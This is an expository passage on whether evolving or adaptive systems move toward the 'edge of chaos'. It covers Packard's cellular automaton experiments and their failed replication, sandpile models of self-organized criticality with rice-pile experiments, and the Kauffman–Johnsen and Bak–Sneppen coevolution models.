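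The value of λ then follows from a ring that contains every possible neighbourhood exactly once. For three-cell rules, 0 0 0 1 0 1 1 1 is such a ring, with the neighbourhoods 000, 001, 010, 101, 011, 111, 110 and 100. One step of any rule uses each entry in its table once, so the next row has as many 1s as the table does. Half the cells in the starting row are 1s and their number can't change, so half the entries in the table must also be 1s, which means λ is 1/2. The same construction works for seven-cell rules with a ring of 128 cells.

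Capcarrère and Sipper's result also holds when the task is to decide whether the share of 1s exceeds a different threshold, such as a third. So λ doesn't depend on the threshold, at least for perfect rules, although Mitchell and colleagues had expected the λ of good rules to depend on it.

The proof also implies that no two-state rule can do Packard's original task perfectly, because a rule that keeps the number of 1s constant cannot turn a mixed row into all 1s. In *Density classification on infinite lattices and trees*, Bušić, Fatès and colleagues (2011) credit Land and Belew with the first proof that no rule classifies rings of every size correctly, and extend it to rules that involve chance. Some of those rules can still come as close to perfect as one likes.

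A task that can be performed perfectly only at λ = 1/2 is a poor test of whether evolution favours critical values. If rules near 1/2 do well, that reflects the task's symmetry and doesn't show that computing in general is easier there. Another task might favour rules near 0.23 for a reason just as specific to that task. Mitchell and colleagues agreed that results from any single task don't support a conclusion about computing in general, but they also thought a useful general hypothesis about computation should hold for tasks like this one.

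### How far drift alone would take the population

Drift pushes the population toward λ = 1/2 as well. In a random table, each of the 128 entries is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so λ, the fraction of 1s, has a mean of 1/2 and a standard deviation of 1/(2√128), or about 0.044.

Packard's lower peak, at 0.23, is therefore about six standard deviations below the centre. Fewer than one random table in a billion has a λ that low. His upper peak is more than seven standard deviations above the centre. The peaks at 0.43 and 0.57 are 1.6 standard deviations from the centre, well within the range that chance would produce.

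Mitchell and colleagues measured the effect of drift by running their program 30 more times, choosing the 50 survivors at random instead of by fitness. Most rules had moved close to λ = 1/2 by generation 10, and they continued to gather there. Mutation pushes λ toward 1/2, just as turning over coins at random pushes the share of heads toward half. Crossover adds to this effect, because joining half of a low-λ table to half of a high-λ table makes one with a λ in between.

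This control run makes chance a less likely explanation for Packard's result. Drift alone would have erased his peaks, so something in his program must have kept the rules away from the centre, though not necessarily selection for good performance.

Drift also limits what the 1993 result can show, because the rules would have gathered near 1/2 even if λ made no difference to performance. They moved there somewhat faster with selection on, which suggests that selection was pushing in the same direction. The clearest sign of selection came at about generation 35, when the central peak began to shrink and two peaks grew on either side of it. Drift can't explain this change, because it would leave more than half of all rules in the central bin.

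### Four strategies and two peaks

To explain the two peaks, Mitchell and colleagues looked at how the best rules worked at different stages. Each run went through roughly the same four epochs:

| Epoch | Usual start | What the best rules did | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | generation 0 | nothing organised | about 0.5 |
| 2 | generations 1 to 10 | turned neighbourhoods of mostly 0s into 0 and of mostly 1s into 1 | 0.6 to 0.7 |
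| 3 | by generation 20 | expanded large blocks of one state | 0.75 to 0.85 |
| 4 | by generation 40 | did the same with fewer errors | 0.90 to 0.95 |

In the first epoch, rules with extreme values of λ had a slight advantage. A table of almost all 0s correctly classifies every row with a majority of 0s and gets a little partial credit on the others.

A genetic algorithm can easily find the second epoch's strategy because of how the string is laid out. The string's first 64 digits belong to neighbourhoods that begin with 0, which tend to have more 0s, and its last 64 belong to those that begin with 1. A single cut in the middle can therefore join a good first half to a good second half. A great many rules of this kind exist, and their λ is close to 1/2.

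The third epoch began when a rule appeared that expanded any large block of one state and otherwise turned most of the row into the other state. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das describe a rule from their later experiments that expands any block of at least seven 1s. On a ring of 149 cells, such a block appears by chance in about 2% of rows that are 30% 1s and in about 97% of rows that are 70% 1s, so the rule is usually right when the majority is large. When 1s and 0s are equally common, a block appears in about 44% of rows, and the rule is not much better than guessing.

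Rules like this work better away from λ = 1/2. A rule that expands blocks of 1s gives the wrong answer if it creates such a block in a row of mostly 0s. This is less likely when most of the rule's entries lead to 0, so these rules had λ around 0.43. Rules that expand blocks of 0s had λ around 0.57 for the same reason. Whichever kind a run found first took over its population, and no run developed both. Improvements were also harder to find at exactly λ = 1/2, where there are far more rules to search.

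Mitchell and colleagues call this symmetry breaking, because the evolved rules treat 1s and 0s differently although the task doesn't. It raised fitness quickly, but they concluded in 1994 that this early gain kept the program from finding the best strategies. To match the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule, a population that had specialised in expanding one state would need to evolve rules that expand both, which requires a careful balance between entries scattered across the whole table.

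Selection moved each population to a region where improvements were easy to find, and then kept it there. More generally, selection might not reach the best computers even if they did lie at the edge of chaos.

### An unexplained difference

Mitchell and colleagues checked whether their own choices had produced the result:

- They extended 16 of the 30 runs to 300 generations. Fitness did not improve, and the two peaks stayed where they were.
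- They ran the experiment 30 more times without partial credit, so that a single wrong cell at the end counted as a failure. The same strategies evolved, again with two peaks close to 1/2 and a best score of about 0.95.
- They added a rule to keep the population varied, as Packard had done. In these 20 runs, the program rejected any new string that differed from the 50 survivors in fewer than 38 digits on average. The distribution of λ was very similar.
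- They bred new rules only from the survivors, as Packard had done, instead of from the whole population. This changed little apart from the speed.

Mitchell, Hraber and Crutchfield could not rerun Packard's program exactly because they could not obtain some of its details, including the precise population size and mutation rate. Packard told them that his program had a much higher mutation rate than theirs and regularly added new random rules with various values of λ. They suspected that this extra randomness had slowed the search and stopped his rules from converging on λ = 1/2, but they wrote that they did not know what caused the difference between the two results.

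Randomness doesn't fully explain Packard's peaks. A higher mutation rate would push the population toward 1/2 even more strongly, and new rules from all parts of the scale would spread it out instead of gathering it in two places. Mitchell and colleagues suggested two other mechanisms that may have combined with the randomness. One is an imbalance in the test rows, which would give rules at one end of the scale an early advantage. The other is the symmetry breaking they saw in their own runs. Either is consistent with each of Packard's runs settling at a single peak. Without fitness data for his rules, we can't tell whether those at the peaks were any better than the rest.

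The 1993 replication is therefore inconclusive about what happened in Packard's program. The stronger evidence against his interpretation is that the best rule for the task had λ = 1/2 and none of his rules performed as well. Mitchell and colleagues concluded that the edge-of-chaos claim is false if it means that every rule capable of complex computation must lie near a critical λ. If it is about the average rule at each λ, they thought it was still too vague to test, because nobody had properly defined average behaviour, computing ability or the edge of chaos.

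They had shown only that they could not reproduce the published evidence, and they left both claims open. Crutchfield and Karl Young had already studied a different kind of system, a simple equation that generates a series of numbers, and found that the series becomes abruptly more computationally complex at the onset of chaos.

Both experiments also used λ to judge how close the evolved rules were to the edge of chaos, but λ does not reliably predict how any single rule behaves. The best evolved rules, like the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule, settle down despite having λ near 1/2. The task favours such behaviour from the outset because it requires a final row that never changes, and a rule that stayed chaotic would fail whatever its λ.

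### Better rules for the same task

In later work, the same group found that evolution could sometimes produce better rules than those of 1993. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das report 300 runs of a modified program that gave no partial credit and kept only the top 20 rules in each generation. Most runs again led to block-expanding rules, but several produced a different strategy that relied on moving signals. They then tested one rule of each kind on 10,000 random rows of three lengths:

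| Rule | λ | 149 cells | 599 cells | 999 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-cell majority | 0.50 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Block-expanding | 0.40 | 0.652 | 0.515 | 0.503 |
| Signal-based | 0.49 | 0.769 | 0.725 | 0.714 |

The values of λ come from counting the 1s in the published rule tables, which number 64, 51 and 63 out of 128.

These scores are lower than the fitness figures because the test is harder. In a random row of 149 cells, the number of 1s is between 69 and 80 about two thirds of the time, so most rows have only a slim majority of 1s or 0s. Even the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule is right only about 81.5% of the time on this test, according to Capcarrère and Sipper.

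The block-expanding rule gets worse on longer rows because a longer row is more likely to contain a block of seven 1s. Among rows with equal numbers of 1s and 0s, about 44% contain such a block at 149 cells, 90% at 599 and 98% at 999. At 999 cells, the rule therefore turns almost every row into all 1s and is right about half the time.

The signal-based rule works much like a mirror image of the Gacs–Kurdyumov–Levin rule. It first sorts the row into stretches of 0s, stretches of 1s and stretches that alternate between the two. Mitchell, Crutchfield and Das call the boundaries between these stretches particles. The six kinds of particle each move at a fixed speed of up to three cells per step. When two particles collide, they either turn into another kind or disappear, and the collisions determine which of two neighbouring stretches is longer.

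These particles store information, carry it over long distances and change it when they meet. Langton had argued that any computer must be able to do all three, and the signal-based rule supports that part of his argument. But he expected these abilities in rules near a critical λ, and this rule's λ of 0.49 is not near a critical value.

Most runs probably missed this strategy because the test rows became too easy. With proportions of 1s ranging evenly from 0 to 1, most rows have a clear majority, and a block-expanding rule classifies them well. When the group used only random rows, nearly all of which have close to equal numbers of 0s and 1s, the program rarely found any good rules to start from. The group suggested letting the test rows evolve too, so they would become harder as the rules improved.

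A later evolutionary search by Wolz and de Oliveira, described in *Very Effective Evolutionary Techniques for Searching Cellular Automata Rule Spaces*, found a few thousand rules that outperformed the best one known at the time. *Unitary Quantum Cellular Automata for Density Classification* (2025) uses a genetic algorithm to search for quantum cellular automata, whose rules vary continuously instead of coming from a finite list. Like the block-expanding rule, a quantum rule that works for one length may fail at others.

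Since no single two-state rule can be perfect, other researchers have changed the problem slightly. *Solution of the Density Classification Problem with Two Cellular Automata Rules* solves it with two three-cell rules, applied one after the other. Under the first, rule 184, each 1 moves one place to the right whenever that place holds a 0, like a car moving forward in traffic. This spreads the 1s out without changing their number. If 1s are in the majority, some of them end up next to each other but no two 0s do. The second rule, the majority rule, then expands the blocks of 1s until they fill the row.

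*A sequential solution to the density classification task using an intermediate alphabet* (2024) lists other approaches, such as running several rows in parallel. Bušić and colleagues proved that cells on an infinite square grid with randomly chosen starting states can classify density if each takes the majority state of itself and its neighbours to the north and east. This rule has a λ of 1/2, as do rule 184 and the three-cell majority rule.

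### Later support for the evolution claim

After the dispute over Packard's experiment, researchers continued to study the idea that systems adapt toward the edge of chaos. Teuscher's 2022 review covers criticism of the idea as well as demonstrations of it in many fields, in systems that receive some kind of feedback. For example, *Evolution of Neural Dynamics in an Ecological Model* (2018) reports that natural selection moved the neural networks of simulated animals toward the edge of chaos. Such results may support the evolution claim in other systems, but they do not retest Packard's rules, task or program.

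The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in the online notebook *The Edge of Chaos*, cites the failed replication and questions the reasoning behind the claim that adaptive systems evolve toward the edge of chaos. Shalizi argues that nervous systems, immune systems and gene networks evolve to produce actions that help an organism survive and reproduce, not to transmit information or to be flexible in some general sense. The bacterium *E. coli*, for instance, benefits from being able to digest lactose when there is no other food, regardless of how much information flows through its gene network. On this view, selection would lead to the edge of chaos only where being there helped the organism do something it needed to do.

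## Sandpiles that reach a critical state without selection

Bak and colleagues introduced the sandpile model of self-organized criticality in 1987, a year before Packard's experiment. Nothing in the model reproduces, competes or performs a task.

### How the sandpile works

The pile is a square grid, and each cell holds some grains. Grains land one at a time on randomly chosen cells. When a cell has four grains, it topples, sending one grain to each of its four neighbours. If this brings a neighbour up to four, the neighbour topples too. A cell at the edge has fewer than four neighbours, so when it topples, some of its grains fall off the grid. The next grain lands only when every cell has three grains or fewer. The topplings that one grain sets off form an avalanche, and the avalanche's size is the number of topplings.

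Suppose a 3 × 3 grid has three grains in every cell, and one more lands in the centre:

| Stage | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row | Cells that topple next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grain lands | 3 3 3 | 3 4 3 | 3 3 3 | centre |
| After 1 toppling | 3 4 3 | 4 0 4 | 3 4 3 | four side cells |
| After 5 topplings | 5 0 5 | 0 4 0 | 5 0 5 | centre and four corners |
| After 10 topplings | 1 3 1 | 3 0 3 | 1 3 1 | none |

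Each side cell drops one grain off the grid and each corner drops two, so the pile loses 12 of its 28 grains. The order of the topplings makes no difference, because each cell topples the same number of times in any order. *Controlling avalanche sizes in the Abelian sandpile model* (de Jongh, Járai and colleagues, 2026) credits the physicist Deepak Dhar with the proof.

If the centre had held two grains instead of three, the new grain would have brought it to three and nothing would have toppled. The avalanche also changes the effect of the next grain, which will cause one toppling if it lands on a side cell and none if it lands anywhere else.

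### Why the pile becomes critical

*Describing Self-organized Criticality as a continuous phase transition* (Manna, 2025) explains how a pile grows from an empty grid. At first, cells absorb nearly every grain, and the few avalanches are small. As the cells fill up, avalanches get larger and reach the edge more often. Eventually, as many grains fall off as land, on average, and the pile stops growing. On a very large grid, the average cell then holds 17/8 (2.125) grains.

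This is well below the maximum of three. Bak and colleagues explained that a pile can't stay at the maximum everywhere, because any added grain would start a chain reaction across the whole grid, as in the example. The chain reaction leaves some cells with fewer grains, and these cells block later avalanches. Bak and colleagues argued that the collapse stops as soon as there are enough of these cells to keep a disturbance from spreading indefinitely.

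On average, one grain must leave the grid for each grain that lands, and this balance determines the average size of an avalanche. A toppling cell sends one grain in each direction, so each grain can be treated as taking a random walk until it leaves the grid. On a grid with L cells on each side, the walk takes a number of steps roughly proportional to L², and each toppling moves four grains one step each. De Jongh and colleagues use a formula from Dhar that makes this connection exact. It gives an average of 0.82 topplings per grain on the 3 × 3 grid, about 370 on a 100 × 100 grid and about 35,000 on a 1,000 × 1,000 grid.

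The branching ratio, σ, must therefore approach 1 as the grid grows. If it stayed at 0.9, for example, avalanches would average no more than 10 topplings. On a large grid, grains would then land faster than they left and pile up until σ rose. If σ stayed above 1, large avalanches would remove grains faster than new ones arrived.

However, a large average size doesn't prove that avalanches come in all sizes. A pile could also stay in balance if its whole surface collapsed at regular intervals, with long quiet periods in between.

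*Paths to Self-Organized Criticality*, by Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues, explains the critical state by comparing the pile with a closed version, in which no grains enter or leave. The closed pile's density, or average number of grains per cell, stays at whatever value someone chooses. Toppling eventually stops if that value is below a critical density and continues indefinitely if it is above. The open pile gains grains only when nothing is toppling and loses them only when something is. Its density therefore rises when it is too low and falls when it is too high, so it can settle only at the critical density.

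Dickman and colleagues tested this on Manna's variant of the sandpile, in which a cell with at least two grains sends two of them to randomly chosen neighbours. The critical density was about 0.949 in a closed row of cells, and the density in an open row approached that value as the row got longer.

This transition separates piles that come to rest from piles that never do, which isn't quite the same as separating order from chaos. Under the original toppling rule, a closed pile on a finite grid must eventually repeat itself, like any cellular automaton on a finite row, so endless toppling doesn't show that small differences keep growing.

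### Does the pile stop exactly at the critical point?

The original sandpile seems to settle close to its critical density, but not exactly at it. In *Driving sandpiles to criticality and beyond* (2009), Fey, Levine and Wilson found that the closed pile has a critical density of 2.125288, while the open pile settles at 2.125. Their simulations suggest that the open pile rises to the first value and then slowly falls to the second. The gap is only about one part in 7,000, but it contradicts the claim by Bak and colleagues that a pile stays at the critical point once it gets there.

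Mathematicians have proved that a related model, activated random walk, does stay there. In this model, particles move at random along a row. A particle on its own may fall asleep, and another can wake it by landing on the same cell. In *The density conjecture for activated random walk* (2024), Hoffman, Johnson and Junge proved that the open and closed versions have the same critical density in one dimension. In a second paper, *The hockey-stick conjecture for activated random walk* (2024), they proved that the density of the open version rises steadily to this value as particles arrive and then stays there. This was the first proof that a sandpile model behaves as Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld had described.

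### The sizes of avalanches

In the 1987 simulations, Bak and colleagues did not add grains one at a time. They overloaded a grid, let it collapse until it stopped, and then triggered a single cell and counted how many cells the disturbance reached. They did this for 200 grids of 50 × 50 cells. The number of disturbances of size s fell roughly as a power of s:

D(s) ∝ s^(−τ), with τ ≈ 0.98

Disturbances of exactly 100 cells were therefore about a tenth as common as those of exactly 10. But there are ten times as many sizes between 100 and 1,000 as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contained nearly equal numbers of disturbances. In three dimensions, on grids of 20 × 20 × 20 cells, τ was about 1.35, which makes large disturbances rarer than in two dimensions. The power law held over about a hundredfold range of sizes in two dimensions and broke down at sizes close to that of the grid.

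Later work has not confirmed a single value of τ for the original sandpile. In *25 Years of Self-Organized Criticality*, Watkins, Pruessner and colleagues (2015) write that nobody has fully determined how its avalanches scale, and that the sandpile shows rather little self-organized criticality even though it is the best-known model of it. They consider Manna's variant a much better example because its power laws stay the same when the grid or other details change. For the one-dimensional Manna model, Dickman and colleagues measured τ ≈ 1.10, with avalanche size counted in topplings instead of cells.

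### What self-organized criticality requires

Grains must arrive much more slowly than they topple. If new grains land while an avalanche is still running, avalanches merge into continuous activity. Larger piles need grains to arrive even more slowly because their avalanches last longer.

Each cell must also have a threshold. If cells passed on every grain immediately, the pile would never store enough grains for one more to release many.

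Finally, toppling must conserve grains, or nearly so, except at the edges. If one toppling in a hundred destroyed a grain, avalanches could not average more than 100 topplings, however large the grid, because a higher average would destroy grains faster than they arrived. Dickman and colleagues note that a pile can lose grains anywhere, as long as the rate of loss is close to zero.

The forest-fire model is an example without conservation. Trees grow on empty cells, lightning occasionally ignites one, and the fire spreads to neighbouring trees and destroys them. According to Dickman and colleagues, trees must grow slowly compared with the speed of a fire, and lightning must be rare compared with growth. Even then, Watkins and colleagues report, the model does not produce proper scaling. They suggest that thresholds, avalanches and slow driving may be enough for self-organized criticality,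 but acknowledge that cases like this one may mean the list is incomplete.

### Is slow driving a form of tuning?

*Self-organized criticality as an absorbing-state phase transition*, by Dickman, Vespignani and Zapperi, argues that sandpile models are critical only when two parameters, the rates at which grains arrive and disappear, are essentially zero. The original model sets both rates there from the start, so the paper calls it critical "by definition". This was an objection to the sandpile's main appeal, which was that nobody has to set a parameter.

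The computer program makes it easy to overlook that the sandpile model depends on grains being added slowly. The program checks whether anything is still toppling before it drops the next grain, which Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues compare to babysitting. We can remove this check by letting grains land at a constant rate, whatever the pile is doing. But the pile then reaches a critical state only if we set that rate extremely low, so the model does have a parameter.

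One reply is that making something slow is much easier than setting it to an exact value. Watkins and colleagues reserve the term "tuning" for parameters that need a specific value other than zero or infinity. Iron, for example, isn't critical if it is too hot or too cold, but no rate of adding grains is too slow for a sandpile. If the rate is low but not zero, the pile still looks critical up to some avalanche size, and lowering the rate raises that limit. Many natural processes are this slow. Continental plates move a few centimetres a year, while an earthquake lasts seconds or minutes.

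The objection does show that self-organized criticality isn't free of parameters. Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues conclude that the term is best kept for systems that are driven slowly from outside and have an ordinary transition between rest and activity. But the mechanism that drops the grains needs no information about the critical density and doesn't have to steer the pile toward it. The objection doesn't refute this part of the original claim, which is the part that matters most for the claim about evolution.

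### Experiments on real piles

Real sand did not behave like the model. Experimenters who added sand slowly saw large avalanches at fairly regular intervals, with little activity in between. According to Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues, avalanches in small piles could fit a power law over a limited range, but larger piles showed the regular pattern.

The cause is the momentum of rolling grains. A sandpile gets steeper until it reaches the steepest angle it can hold. Once grains start to roll, they keep rolling even after the slope has dropped below that angle. *Emergence and complexity in theoretical models of self-organized criticality* (2017) describes how a large avalanche scours the surface and carries material away. This leaves the slope well below the angle at which it gave way, and the pile has to build up again before the next slide. The grains added and lost still balance, but the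 pile keeps overshooting the critical point instead of settling there.

Researchers in Oslo therefore tried rice, whose grains roll less easily. In *Avalanche dynamics in a pile of rice* (1996), Frette, Christensen, Malthe-Sørenssen and colleagues report that a pile of elongated grains became critical but a pile of less elongated grains did not. They concluded that self-organized criticality is less universal than its inventors had supposed and depends on how the grains lose energy. As *Transition to Self-Organized Criticality in a Rice-Pile Model* summarizes the results, the frequency of large avalanches fell with size as a power law for elongated grains and faster than that for rounder ones.

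*Stretched exponentials and power laws in granular avalanching* attributes this difference to how the grains move. Rice can roll as single grains or slide in clusters, and friction quickly stops a sliding cluster. The paper's model predicts a power law whenever sliding clusters dominate the flow.

The Oslo group measured rice-pile avalanches by the energy they released and found that small avalanches of different energies were about equally common. Amaral and Lauritsen reproduced this flat part of the distribution in *Energy avalanches in a rice-pile model*. For large avalanches, however, their model gave a power law with an exponent of 1.53, which differs from the experimental value.

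A later experiment, *Avalanche dynamics, surface roughening and self-organized criticality* (2003), studied avalanches across the surface of a three-dimensional rice pile. Avalanche sizes followed a power law with an exponent of 1.21, up to a cutoff that grew almost exactly as the square of the system's length. This suggests that only the size of the pile limited the avalanches. If the avalanches had a typical size that didn't depend on the pile's size, the cutoff would stay the same as the pile grew.

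Dickman, Muñoz and colleagues think the cleanest experimental examples are probably some magnetic materials and superconductors. As a magnetic field slowly increases, the boundaries between differently magnetized regions of a magnet move in jumps, and the jump sizes follow a power law over more than a thousandfold range. These boundaries have almost no momentum, so they don't overshoot the way sand does.

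In their 1988 paper, which Hoffman, Johnson and Junge quote, Bak and colleagues wrote that they were interested in a general kind of dynamics and "not in sand piles, per se". The failure with sand is therefore not a failure of the model as they intended it, but it does show that slow driving and a threshold are not enough to make a physical system critical.

### Reaching a critical state without adapting

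The grains in a sandpile don't differ in any way that matters, and they don't reproduce, so selection can't act on them. It doesn't act on whole arrangements of grains either. A 3 × 3 grid has 262,144 possible arrangements with at most three grains per cell. Once the pile has stopped growing, it visits only 100,352 of them, and in the long run it visits each of those equally often, regardless of how well the arrangement stores information or survives large avalanches.

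The sandpile therefore shows that a system can reach a critical state, but not that adaptation leads there. It provides a comparison for the claim about evolution, much as the runs with randomly chosen survivors did for Mitchell and colleagues. If a brain or ecosystem turns out to be critical, slow driving and thresholds could explain that instead of selection.

These two explanations can be told apart to some extent, because the sandpile mechanism can't explain a critical state in a system that constantly receives strong input or loses much of what its parts pass on. Something else, possibly selection, would have to keep such a system critical. However, a power law in avalanche sizes isn't enough to show that a system is critical. Watkins and colleagues point out that some sandpile models in which grains move in only one direction produce such a power law even though different parts of the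 pile are uncorrelated.

Selection and self-organization could also work together. The rice experiments show that a property of the grains can determine whether the pile becomes critical. If a comparable property of nerve cells were heritable, selection could favour or oppose it, and the cells' own dynamics would then determine whether the network becomes critical.

Selection might well work against the critical state where large avalanches do harm. De Jongh and colleagues calculated when it is best to remove a grain before the next one lands, if every toppling and every removal carries a penalty. For a row of 99 cells, the best policy is to remove a grain whenever there is one, provided the penalty for a removal is no greater than for one toppling. As the removal penalty rises, it is best to remove grains only from a shrinking stretch in the middle, where they have furthest to travel. Leaving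 the pile alone is best only when the penalty for a removal is at least as great as for 1,250 topplings. An organism that could limit its avalanches with little effort would therefore have good reason to stay away from the critical state its dynamics would otherwise reach.

Bak and Kim Sneppen later added a form of selection to such models, in a simulation that repeatedly replaces the least fit species and its neighbours.

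## Simulated agents that adapt to one another

How well a species or a learning agent does may depend on what the others are doing. Researchers have built several models in which such agents evolve or learn, and some of these models settle close to a boundary between order and chaos. A model supports the claim that adaptive systems evolve toward this boundary only if selection can change whatever sets the distance from it, which was not possible in the best-known early model.

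### Kauffman and Johnsen's coevolving species

Kauffman had already studied order and chaos in his gene-switch models, known as random Boolean networks. For coevolution, Kauffman and Johnsen represented each species as a string of N genes, each 0 or 1. Every gene contributes a number between 0 and 1 to the species' fitness. That number depends on the gene's own state and on the states of K other genes in the same species. The program draws the numbers at random at the start and then keeps them fixed. A species' fitness is the average of its genes' contributions. Kauffman and Johnsen give an example with N = 3 and K = 2:

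| Genotype | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.70 |

A species mutates one gene at a time and keeps the change only if its fitness rises. From genotype 000, it can move straight to 100, the highest fitness peak. It can also move to 001, then 011, then 111, a lower peak where it gets stuck because each of the three possible mutations would reduce its fitness.

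K determines how many peaks there are. If K is 0, each gene has a best state regardless of the others, so there is only one peak. A random species has to change about half its genes to reach it. If K is N − 1, every mutation replaces every gene's contribution with an unrelated number. With 24 genes, there are then about 670,000 peaks, and a typical climb takes about three steps. These peaks are lower, because a state that raises one gene's contribution often reduces another's.

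Kauffman and Johnsen made the species coevolve by letting each gene's contribution to fitness also depend on C genes in each neighbouring species. When the frog changes, the fly's fitness changes, and the fly may no longer be at a peak. S is the total number of species.

If all the species are at peaks at the same time, none can improve and the ecosystem freezes in what game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. Whether it freezes soon depends roughly on whether K is greater than C times the number of neighbours. *Models of Extinction* explains that when K is large, a species reaches a peak after changing only a few genes, which is unlikely to disturb its neighbours. When K is small, it changes many genes on the way up, so its neighbours have to adapt, and they disturb others in turn. *Introduction to the statistical theory of Darwinian evolution* describes this as a chain reaction, for a version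 of the model with the most rugged landscapes possible. The frozen state becomes unstable once the branching ratio, σ, exceeds 1, meaning that one species' adaptation forces more than one other to adapt, on average.

In Kauffman and Johnsen's simulations with K = 10 and C = 2, four species that all affected one another soon stopped changing, but eight or sixteen species were still changing after 8,000 generations. They called this continued change chaotic because the species' fitness kept fluctuating widely. They did not test whether small differences between nearly identical ecosystems grow over time.

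### The best value of K

Kauffman and Johnsen's main result comes from simulations of 25 species on a 5 × 5 grid, with N = 24 and C = 1. Each species interacted with its two, three or four nearest neighbours. They ran 50 such ecosystems for 200 generations at each value of K they tried. Average fitness was highest when K was about 8 to 10.

Freezing also began here. No ecosystem froze within 200 generations at K = 8 or below. Some froze gradually at K = 10, and they froze quickly at 14 and 22. Species settled on poor peaks at higher values of K, while at lower values they spent little time near any peak because their neighbours kept changing the landscape.

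Other results suggest that the boundary and the best K are less definite than this. Two species with K below C still reached an equilibrium given enough time, so longer runs on the grid might have shown freezing at lower K. The rule of thumb would put the boundary at 4 for a species with four neighbours, rather than 8 to 10. When Kauffman and Johnsen added changing population sizes, the best K they tried was 2 for ecosystems with up to four neighbours per species and 4 for those with up to eight.

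The effect of C on fitness also depends on the number of genes. In simulations of two coevolving species, *Sex and Coevolution* (2019) found that with 20 genes, fitness fell significantly as C increased only when C was at least as large as K. With 100 genes, it fell at every K tested, from 0 to 10. The balance between K and C that Kauffman and Johnsen found may therefore depend partly on their use of only 24 genes.

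Near the best K, avalanches also seemed to come in many sizes. Kauffman and Johnsen took frozen ecosystems, changed the outside environment of one randomly chosen species, and counted the adaptations in the resulting avalanche. Avalanche sizes roughly followed a power law at K = 10 but not at 14 or 20. But this is weak evidence for a power law, because they measured only 228 avalanches at K = 10, in ecosystems of 25 species.

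### Would species evolve toward that value?

No species changed its K during a run, so these simulations show where fitness is highest but not whether evolution leads there. To test whether a species would gain from such a change, Kauffman and Johnsen gave two species a different K from the rest of the grid. When the rest had a K of 0, 2, 14 or 23, the two did better with a K closer to 8–10. When the rest had a K of 8–10, the two did worse with any other value.

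That result partly answers an objection in *Models of Extinction* that natural selection favours fitter individuals and does not maximize the average fitness of an ecosystem. But in Kauffman and Johnsen's own runs with two species, which the review also cites, both species did better with different values of K than when both had the value that maximized average fitness. *Models of Extinction* argues that species free to change K would probably end up with a range of values.

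Kauffman and Johnsen suggested three ways a new value of K might spread. A mutation that links two genes might happen to raise fitness immediately, it might make almost no difference and spread by chance, or it might help the individual's descendants coevolve better later. Only the third would favour the boundary, and its benefit comes long after the mutation.

In *Mass Extinctions vs. Uniformitarianism in Biological Evolution*, Bak and Paczuski reject the model as an example of self-organized criticality because someone has to set C carefully to make the ecosystem critical. They cite a mathematical proof that the ecosystem does not move to the critical state by itself. According to *Models of Extinction*, though, the argument covers only the most rugged landscapes, with K = N − 1, and the general question remains open.

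*Models of Extinction* describes two later, unpublished simulations that did allow K to evolve. In the version by Kauffman and Neumann, a species can mutate a gene, raise or lower its K by 1, do nothing, or lose its place to a copy of another species that would be fitter there. The program picks whichever option improves fitness most. The species' K values converged near the boundary regardless of where they started, and the number of species dying out at each step approximately followed a power law.

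Bak and Kauffman then ran simulations in which K could evolve but species could not invade one another's places, and apparently found no movement toward the critical state. If both results are right, evolving K isn't enough to produce that movement, and invasion contributes to it. Invasion makes the species more alike because successful ones spread copies of themselves. That could explain why they end up with similar values of K, but not why those values are near the boundary.

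*Where Does (Co)evolution Lead to?* (2015) proposes that adaptive systems evolve toward "regions of maximum adaptability", of which the edge of chaos would be a special case. In its simulation, one population evolves to catch another, which evolves to escape, and stronger selection pushes both toward these regions.

### Bak and Sneppen's simpler model

Bak and Sneppen's model replaces genes with a single number between 0 and 1 for each species, which can stand for its fitness. The species are arranged in a ring. At every step, the program finds the species with the lowest number and gives new random numbers to that species and its two neighbours. The neighbours get new numbers because their surroundings have changed.

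At first the numbers are spread evenly, and the lowest is close to 0. Its replacement is almost certain to be higher, so low numbers gradually disappear. This can't continue indefinitely, because the higher the lowest number is, the more likely a new one is to fall below it. On a long ring, it stops at a threshold of about 0.667. All species then have numbers above the threshold, except a few in the part of the ring that is changing.

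An avalanche starts when a replacement puts at least one species below the threshold, and ends when all are above it again. Here is a short one on a ring of eight species, with made-up random numbers and the lowest number in bold:

| Step | Numbers around the ring |
|---|---|
| Start | 0.91  0.75  0.83  **0.70**  0.88  0.95  0.79  0.86 |
| 1 | 0.91  0.75  **0.34**  0.92  0.77  0.95  0.79  0.86 |
| 2 | 0.91  0.81  0.58  **0.12**  0.77  0.95  0.79  0.86 |
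| 3 | 0.91  0.81  0.73  0.96  **0.69**  0.95  0.79  0.86 |

The avalanche lasts three steps and stays in one part of the ring, although the program searches the whole ring for the lowest number at each step. Bak and Paczuski report that in long simulations the frequency of avalanches fell with size as a power law with an exponent of about 1.07.

The branching ratio helps explain why there is a threshold. Suppose the program picked the two "neighbours" at random from a large population each time. Each replacement draws three new numbers. If the threshold is f, an average of 3f of them fall below it and will need replacing in turn, so σ is 3f and reaches 1 at a threshold of 1/3. On a ring, the same neighbours keep coming up, and a species already below the threshold can't be added to the avalanche a second time, so avalanches spread less easily and the threshold has to be higher before σ reaches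 1.

*Models of Extinction* attributes the difference from Kauffman and Johnsen's model to the Bak–Sneppen rule, which always changes the species with the lowest number, the one most ready to change. Kauffman and Johnsen's species took turns to mutate. If the Bak–Sneppen rule chose species at random, the numbers would stay evenly spread.

The usual justification for this choice assumes slow driving, as in the sandpile. On this reading, a species' number measures the depth of the dip in fitness it must cross to reach another peak. The crossing time grows exponentially with that depth, so if mutations are rare, the species with the shallowest dip will almost always cross first. The program skips the long waits between avalanches, as the sandpile program does.

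The Bak–Sneppen model includes selection, because the least fit species never keeps its fitness value. But its replacement inherits nothing, and its neighbours receive new values however fit they were. The threshold isn't a trait of any species, so no species can gain by evolving a better one. The model shows that removing the least fit species can produce a critical state, but not that a critical population has any advantage.

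### EvoSK: learning agents under selection

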